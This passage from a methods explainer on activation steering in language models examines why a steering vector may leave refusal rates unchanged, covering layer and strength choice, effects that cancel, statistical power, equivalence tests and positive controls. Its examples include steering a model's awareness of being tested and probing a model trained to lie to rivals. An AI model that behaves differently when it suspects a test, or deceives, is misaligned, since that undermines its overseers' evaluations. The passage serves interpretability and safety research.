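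where θ is the angle between the natural change in the activation and that direction. At 45 degrees, the ratio is 1.21. Tanyel and Ayvaz found a median angle of 79.7 degrees at the last activation before the output, for tasks with two possible answers. At that angle, a direction can have about 3.3 times the effect of the whole activation.

One study trained directions in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, changing only the training objective. When the objective rewarded a higher probability of the target word, the median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of the whole activation, depending on the model. When it rewarded matching the whole activation's effect, directions trained from the same starting points differed from that effect by a median of 3.0 per cent. Most of the excess therefore came from the objective. In six of the models, the study also tested 18,221 combinations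 of layer and position in the sentence. The directions trained for a larger effect had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation at 16,489 of them, including some where copying the whole activation had no detectable effect, although the trained directions' effects there were mostly small.

These ratios come from patching and don't transfer to steering, where no real input limits the size of the push, but the reason for the excess still applies. If a researcher trains a vector to make refusals as likely as possible, the training will use any component that helps, even if harmful requests never produce it. Searching many candidate vectors for the strongest effect also favors such components, though less strongly. Even a plain difference of means can exceed anything natural inputs produce if the researcher keeps raising the strength until the model refuses.

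Copying whole activations can also provide a reference for steering. The researcher copies the activations of a harmful request into a matched harmless one, at the same layer and corresponding tokens, and compares the resulting change in the log-odds of refusal with the change from steering. Suppose copying raises the log-odds from −5 to −1, and steering raises them from −5 to 4. Steering then adds 9 units, 5 more than the harmful request's activations added at the same place. Counting refusals could hide this excess, because both interventions might make the model refuse 100 per cent of easier prompts.

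The reference patches a whole activation, so at a late layer it may copy a decision the model has already made, and at a single token it leaves out what other tokens contribute. Steering also does not always have a larger effect than the reference. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, adding an untrained average difference did far less than copying whole activations.

### Different vectors with the same effect

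Even if a vector's effect stays within natural limits, the effect doesn't identify the vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath give a mathematical reason. For a small push, the change in the model's output scores is roughly

change = a J v

where a is the strength and J is a table of how fast each score responds to each entry of the activation. If some other vector u has no effect, so that J u = 0, then v and v + u change the output by the same amount at every strength. The toy vectors (3, 4) and (3, 0), which raise a refusal score equally if it depends only on the first entry, are an example.

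The argument is exact only under this linear approximation. J also differs from prompt to prompt, so a vector with no effect on one prompt may affect another. A real model has far more output scores than activation entries, so possibly no vector leaves every score exactly unchanged. A model is more likely to have many vectors with nearly equal effects than a set with identical effects.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed one vector as a difference of means from 50 pairs of prompts, and a second as the direction in which the same activations varied most. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. They steered with each vector and scored the text for the trait, and the average scores for the two vectors differed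 by less than 0.27 standard deviations in every case. In another test, they added random perpendicular vectors to the difference of means, which changed the scores by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen.

The perpendicular vectors all had length 1, which makes the second test easy to pass. If the original vector had length 20, adding one of them would give a new vector with a cosine of 0.999 to the original, so similar behaviour would be expected. The first test used vectors that differed more, but it compared them with each other and not with an unsteered model, so two vectors that did nothing would count as equivalent. This matters most for sentiment in Llama, where the vectors pointed in largely opposite directions and the scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Both vectors may have changed sentiment through separate mechanisms, or neither may have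 changed it much.

These experiments covered five traits in two models and did not study refusals, so they can't show how many different vectors would produce the same refusal rate. The finding that dissimilar vectors can induce refusals through mostly the same connections is better evidence that several vectors would.

Behaviour alone therefore can't show what a direction represents. In the same toy model, a vector of (3, −4) built from formal and casual requests would raise refusals exactly as much as the harmfulness vector, (3, 4). Anyone who labelled one of them "harmfulness" because of the refusals would have to give the other the same label.

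Measuring other behaviours, such as the model's answers to questions about harm, narrows the choice of vectors. But some vectors differ only in ways that affect none of the measured behaviours, and more steering runs can't distinguish them. To choose between them, a researcher has to look at how real requests change the activations without steering.

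## Why an unchanged refusal rate may prove little

Suppose a researcher adds a vector meant to represent awareness of being tested to a model's activations while it answers 100 borderline requests. The model refuses 50 of them, the same number as without steering. One explanation is that its refusals don't depend on whether it recognises a test. But the rate would also stay the same if the vector didn't represent that awareness, if the researcher added it at the wrong layer, or if it caused some refusals and prevented as many others. The researcher can test each explanation by measuring something else it predicts.

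### A direction that misses the feature

A steering vector computed from too few examples may be mostly noise. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed vectors for Llama 2 7B Chat from 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. When they drew 5 to 30 examples, vectors for the same behaviour varied widely from draw to draw. With 200 to 500 examples, vectors from different draws had cosine similarities above 0.99. A researcher can check for this problem before steering by splitting the examples in half, computing a vector from each half, and comparing the two.

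A stable vector can still represent the wrong thing, because the examples may not separate the feature from another property. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which the model has a secret digit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true digit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on allies could be detecting either. Jayabahu tested such a probe on rivals, using a Gemma 2 9B model trained to lie to them. On a scale where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is exactly backwards, the probe scored 0.006 at identifying the true digit. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000.

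Jayabahu studied only probes, but a steering vector can have the same ambiguity. If the model refuses every harmful example and answers every harmless one, the vector may represent harmfulness, refusal or both. Zhao and colleagues separated the two by including harmful requests the model answered and harmless ones it refused. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, describes a similar check, which alters the input to change the feature and tests whether the same probe's output changes too, without retraining.

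A direction that can be used to detect a feature perfectly may still work poorly for steering. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Llama 3.1 70B from running code when it solved maths problems. A probe distinguished the model's tool-calling steps from its reasoning steps with a score of 1.000. The model still made an average of 1.235 tool calls per problem when steered along the probe's direction, but only 0.235 when steered with the difference of means. A researcher who sees no effect from a probe's direction should therefore try a difference of means as well.

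The examples used to compute a vector can indicate in advance that it will be weak. Braun and colleagues measured the cosine between the difference within each pair of examples and the average difference. If two pairs differ by (3, 1) and (3, −1), the average is (3, 0), and each pair's cosine with it is 0.95. If they differ by (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the cosine is only 0.32. Steering had larger effects on behaviours with higher cosines, and the effect was reversed on fewer questions. The ratio of gap to scatter that Bhattarai and Alhanai used also predicts the size of the effect, and the correlation barely changed when they controlled for differences between datasets or layers. When such a measure is low, a null result is likely whether or not the model uses the feature. However, these correlations come from multiple-choice questions, and a high value doesn't show that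 the vector has the right label.

### The wrong layer, token or strength

In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) added refusal vectors to three chat models, one layer at a time. The effect on multiple-choice refusals peaked about 40 per cent of the way through the network. For tool use, Chen and colleagues chose layers 45 to 60 per cent of the way through. Bigelow and colleagues report that steering typically worked at only one or a few layers and had no clear effect at the others.

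A middle layer is a sensible first choice, but the best layer for refusal may be too late for another feature. If a model detects harmfulness at layer 12 and has turned it into a refusal signal by layer 16, a refusal vector added at layer 20 would still change refusals, but a harmfulness vector added there would not. The researcher therefore has to test the harmfulness vector itself at several layers, then confirm any success on new prompts. The researcher also has to choose carefully which tokens to steer, because a strength that works on the whole prompt may have little effect on generated tokens alone.

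The necessary strength varies even more. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, steered models over a wide range of strengths, both in ordinary chat and as agents using tools over several steps. For each, Pinto fitted a curve and found its midpoint, the strength at which steering had half its full effect. The table gives the midpoints for vectors meant to induce refusals.

| Model | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint as an agent |
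|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.0 | 20.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2,320 | 1,434 |

The units differ between models, so these figures don't show that Gemma is harder to steer. But a researcher who used a strength of 20 in all three models would be far past the midpoint in Llama and below it in Qwen, and would probably see no change in Gemma.

Steering too strongly can also produce a null result. When Pinto steered OLMo 2 7B as an agent, the measured effect was 0.995 at strength 30 but fell to −0.005 at strength 43 because the text had become incoherent. Someone who tested only strength 43 would have missed an almost complete effect. Testing several strengths and counting incoherent responses separately would show whether the steering was too weak or too strong.

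### A feature that one vector can't carry

A difference of means can be zero even when the activations separate two groups perfectly. Suppose the activation is (2, 0) for requests about violence, (−2, 0) for requests about fraud and (0, 0) for harmless requests. With equal numbers of violent and fraudulent requests, the harmful average is (0, 0), the same as the harmless average. The model could still recognise harmful requests by their distance from zero, but subtracting the averages gives a steering vector of zero, and adding it changes nothing.

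If a probe with a hidden layer predicts the feature much more accurately than a linear probe, and both pass the random-label test, the researcher should suspect a structure like this. Estimating separate vectors for violence and fraud would solve the problem in the example.

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) found many behaviours that could not be steered. It suggests three reasons: the examples were too few or too poor, the model doesn't represent the behaviour linearly, or what people regard as one behaviour is several to the model. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), favours non-linearity, but the evidence for it is indirect. A non-linear feature would make the differences between paired examples point in different directions, but so would noisy examples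 or a feature that the model barely represents.

A feature may also occupy several dimensions, so moving an activation along one of them changes only part of the feature. One direction is enough to control safety refusals, but even five together did not reliably control the instructed refusals that Wang and colleagues studied. Researchers can test for this by adding several directions at once, but they then have to compare them with random sets of the same size.

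Finally, a feature may affect refusals only when another feature is also present, as in the AND model. For example, awareness of being tested might matter only when a request is already suspicious. Measuring the vector's effect separately on harmless, borderline and harmful requests would reveal this.

### Effects that cancel

Steering often shifts a model's responses to some prompts in the wrong direction, which can cancel out its effect on other prompts when the results are averaged. Tan and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, and measured how much each extra unit of steering strength favoured the intended answer to each question. For several datasets, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. Braun and colleagues later found reversed effects on about a third of questions overall,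 though the share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets.

When a vector moves about half of the questions the wrong way, it may have real effects in opposite directions or only tiny random ones. The sizes of the changes are more informative. Where the typical effect was small, Tan and colleagues often found two separate clusters of questions, and in some datasets one cluster had a negative effect, which suggests real effects in opposite directions. But Braun and colleagues' average effects were still positive for all seven ways they worded the examples, so cancellation usually weakens an effect without removing it.

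Some of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues balanced the letters "A" and "B" and the words "Yes" and "No" in the examples they used to build their vectors, but the models were still easier to steer towards one letter or word than the other. Gao and colleagues found an average effect of 0.00 after they reversed the answer letters. The effects were positive in 6 to 8 of the 12 combinations of model and contrast, depending on the random control, and negative in the others, so they cancelled out in the average.

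Changes in free-text refusals can cancel out in the same way, and comparing one response per prompt may not reveal it. Suppose a model refuses each of 100 prompts half the time. Steering raises the chance of refusal to 88 per cent for 50 of them and lowers it to 12 per cent for the other 50, so the overall rate stays at 50 per cent. If the researcher samples one response to each prompt with steering and one without, only one of the two will be a refusal for about half of the prompts, but two unsteered responses would differ just as often. Sampling ten responses per prompt in each condition reveals the change. Without steering, most prompts get around five refusals, and with steering they get around nine or around one.

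### Changes that the model undoes

A steered model can go off topic and then correct itself mid-answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models towards irrelevant topics at every generated token. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while the steering promoted text about body positions. It began by writing about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability, although the steering was still on. Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8 per cent of 4,877 steered responses. The rate was below 1 per cent in the four smaller models, and no model restarted in 7,892 unsteered trials.

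The text already in the answer is enough to trigger a restart. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the openings of steered answers to the unsteered model, it corrected itself in 7.0 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent under steering. Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain. When steering continued after an ordinary on-topic passage, the new text scored 30.4 for relevance, compared with 54.5 for the text after a real restart. The wording of the correction may keep the model on topic better than an ordinary passage does, or something inside the model may be counteracting the steering vector.

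Nobody has shown that this kind of recovery happens with refusals, and McKenzie and colleagues did not test steering towards safety-related features. If it does happen, a model might begin "I'm sorry, but" and then answer in full, so a count based on complete responses would miss the initial change. Recovery in 3.8 per cent of responses is too rare to hide a large effect, but that figure includes only explicit restarts, and recoveries without one may be more common. Researchers can check for recovery by measuring the probability of refusal at the first token and by classifying the opening of each response separately from the whole.

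Later layers may also weaken the vector's effect before the model picks a token. Ali and colleagues found that refusal steering had less effect in larger Llama 2 models, and suggest that the additional computation "drowns out" the vector. They fitted a curve with three adjustable parameters to the decline, but used only three models, so the fit does not test the curve's shape. The larger models may also have had larger activations, in which case a vector of the same strength would have changed them proportionally less. Measuring how much of the change remains at later layers would help distinguish these explanations.

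### Floors and ceilings

Since the same push in log-odds moves a refusal rate much less near 0 or 100 per cent, it is also harder to detect there. The table applies a push of +2 at three starting points. Its last column shows roughly how many responses a researcher needs in each arm (with and without steering) to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The formula is

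responses per arm = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

where p is the refusal rate before the push and q is the rate after it.

| Rate before | Rate after | Change | Responses needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 6 points | about 170 |
| 50% | 88% | 38 points | about 20 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 points | about 1,200 |

Although the formula is rough near 0 and 100 per cent, with 100 responses per arm the researcher would almost certainly detect the push on borderline requests and would probably miss it on the others.

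The table assumes that steering adds the same amount to the log-odds wherever the model starts. Bigelow and colleagues tested this assumption in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions about whether it agreed with statements typical of certain personas, such as a psychopathic one. They varied both the steering strength and the number of example answers in the prompt, and fitted the formula

log-odds of the persona's answer = a × strength + b + evidence from the examples

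where a and b are constants. Predictions for strengths they had left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. When the prompt contained many examples, the probability was close to its ceiling at every strength, as the formula implies.

The fit supports log-odds as a scale for average effects at moderate strengths, but none of the tasks involved refusals. The formula also can't hold for each prompt, because Tan and colleagues found many questions on which the same vector had the opposite effect. In another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, Bigelow and colleagues found no clear effect of steering, possibly because their vectors did not capture the behaviour.

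A ceiling may explain why Ali and colleagues found that subtracting the refusal vector changed the models' answers more than adding it did. The researchers suggest that safety training had left more "space" for refusals to fall than to rise. If a model refuses 78 per cent of requests, the average in one of Panickssery and colleagues' chat models, raising the log-odds of refusal by 1 would increase the rate by 13 points, while lowering them by the same amount would reduce it by 21. Researchers can avoid this problem by using borderline requests or by reporting the log-odds of a refusal at the first token.

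### A feature the model doesn't use for refusal

After a researcher rules out these causes, the remaining explanation is that the model represents the feature but does not use it to decide whether to refuse. The null result is then genuine, but it is not evidence that the feature is absent, and a probe may already have shown that it is present.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes an experiment in which models verified facts truthfully or deceptively. The experiment used a sparse autoencoder to find features that influenced a probe, then changed those features inside the model. Changing some features affected only the probe's reading, while changing others also affected the model's behaviour. The second group makes the null result for the first more credible, because it shows that the same experiment could change behaviour.

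A feature that shows no effect under one intervention can still show one under another. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested 405 features by removing them and found no support for 222. When it activated the features instead, 100 of those 222 had the expected effect. The activation test had no matched controls, so general disturbance to the model may account for some of the 100.

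The conclusion also applies only to the behaviour the researcher measured. A model might recognise a test and respond by writing more carefully, yet refuse just as often.

### How large an effect remains possible

Ruling out a small effect takes more requests than ruling out a large one. If a steered model refuses none of 100 harmless requests, its true refusal rate could still be about 3 per cent, because a model with that rate has about a 5 per cent chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of refusing none of them. With no refusals in 1,000 requests, this upper limit falls to about 0.3 per cent.

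Comparing two rates near 50 per cent leaves much more uncertainty. If the model refuses 50 of 100 requests with steering and 50 of another 100 without it, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.071

The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured change of zero, so a rise or fall of up to 14 points remains possible. The researcher would need about 1,570 responses per arm (7.85 × 0.5 / 0.05²) to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change from 50 to 55 per cent.

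Using the same prompts in both arms can reduce this uncertainty, because prompts that give the same result both times contribute nothing to the difference. Suppose the model refuses 50 of the same 100 prompts in each arm, and four outcomes change, two in each direction. The standard error is then √4/100, or 2 points, and the interval extends about 4 points on each side. If 40 outcomes change, 20 in each direction, the standard error is 6.3 points and the interval extends about 12. The refusal rate is unchanged in both cases, but the second result is consistent with a much larger real effect.

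*Outcome Monitors* (2026), a study of AI agents whose tools fail without warning, shows how much the calculation matters. One comparison of 114 pairs of attempts found a difference of exactly zero. The paper states that this comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more, and warns against reading its null results as proof of equivalence. But it also gives the comparison a 95 per cent interval of −5.3 to 5.3 points, which takes the shared tasks into account. The 17-point figure is close to what the formula for independent arms gives, so it probably understates how much the paired comparison ruled out.

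To claim that steering makes no important difference, a researcher needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the data exclude every effect large enough to matter. An ordinary test checks only whether the data are compatible with no effect. The researcher chooses a margin before the experiment, such as 5 percentage points, and claims equivalence only if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference in refusal rate lies between −5 and 5. The interval is 90 per cent because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5 per cent level. With four changed outcomes in 100, the interval runs from −3.3 to 3.3 and the result passes, but with 40 it runs from about −10 to 10 and the result fails. If the experiment instead compares two independent arms with refusal rates near 50 per cent, the researcher needs about 1,710 responses in each arm for an 80 per cent chance of passing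 when the true difference is zero.

### Checking that the test could have worked

A large sample does not help if the vector is wrong or the judge can't recognise refusals. The researcher can test the set-up with a positive control, which means adding a known refusal direction at the same layer and tokens, with the same prompts and judge, and checking that the refusal rate rises. If it doesn't, the null result for the other feature is no evidence that the feature has no effect on refusals.

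The positive control should not be too strong. If a refusal direction raises the refusal rate from 50 to 100 per cent, the experiment has shown only that it can detect a rise of 50 points. A better control uses a lower strength, chosen on separate prompts to raise refusals by about as much as the smallest effect that matters. Researchers should also settle the control and the sample size in advance. Luo and colleagues fixed their positive control, a direction for language, before they had access to the final test data, and used power calculations on synthetic data to choose a design with 512 test items.

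Researchers also need a manipulation check to show that the vector for awareness of being tested changed that awareness, because a positive control does not show this. A probe reading along the steering vector at the steered layer can't serve as the check, since adding the vector automatically raises that reading. The check needs a separate measurement, such as a probe at a later layer or a different behaviour that depends on the feature. For harmfulness, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm. For awareness of being tested, Feng and colleagues measured how often the model mentioned a test. Their steering changed that rate only slightly, so they could have learned very little from an unchanged refusal rate.

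Positive controls need their own manipulation checks. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tests whether removing a feature from small Pythia language models harms the prediction of a related word more than that of other words. Its positive control removes the direction along which the related word's score rises fastest, which should harm the prediction of that word most.

| Model and layer | Control detected | Control had the wrong effect |
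|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, layer 4 | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 8 | 100% | 0% |
| Pythia 410M, layer 8 | 7% | 93% |
| Pythia 410M, layer 16 | 55% | 19% |

In 93 per cent of cases, removing the direction harmed the word less than it harmed other words, so the control had failed. The other 7 per cent therefore doesn't show that the test is insensitive. The paper relies on the control only in the smaller model, and acknowledges a weakness even there, because the same score determines both whether the control worked and whether the test detected it.

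### From a null result to a belief

How far a null result should change a researcher's mind depends on how likely the experiment was to detect a real effect. Every probability in this example is an assumption. Before the experiment, the researcher gives a 50 per cent chance that the model uses the feature for refusal, meaning that a real change in the feature would move the refusal rate by at least 5 points. If the model doesn't use it, the experiment has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. After a null result,

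chance that the model uses the feature = 0.5 × (1 − d) / [0.5 × (1 − d) + 0.5 × 0.95]

where d is the chance of detecting the effect if the model does use the feature.

Without any checks, d might be low. Suppose the vector has a 60 per cent chance of changing the right feature. If it does, the layer, tokens and strength have a 75 per cent chance of being suitable, and if they are, the count has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Then d = 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.36. The formula gives 0.32/(0.32 + 0.475), or about 40 per cent, so the null result lowers the researcher's belief by only 10 percentage points.

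A successful manipulation check justifies raising the first figure and part of the second, because it shows that the feature changed at the layer and strength used. A weak positive control that raises refusals as expected justifies raising the third, because it shows that an intervention at that layer can still change refusals. If the three figures become 0.97, 0.97 and 0.96, d is about 0.90. The same null result then leaves a probability of 0.05/(0.05 + 0.475), or just under 10 per cent.

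Even together, the two checks can miss problems. For example, the feature might affect refusals only alongside another feature that none of the prompts contained. If the researcher puts the chance of this at 20 per cent, d falls from 0.90 to 0.72, and the chance that the model uses the feature rises from just under 10 per cent to 23 per cent.
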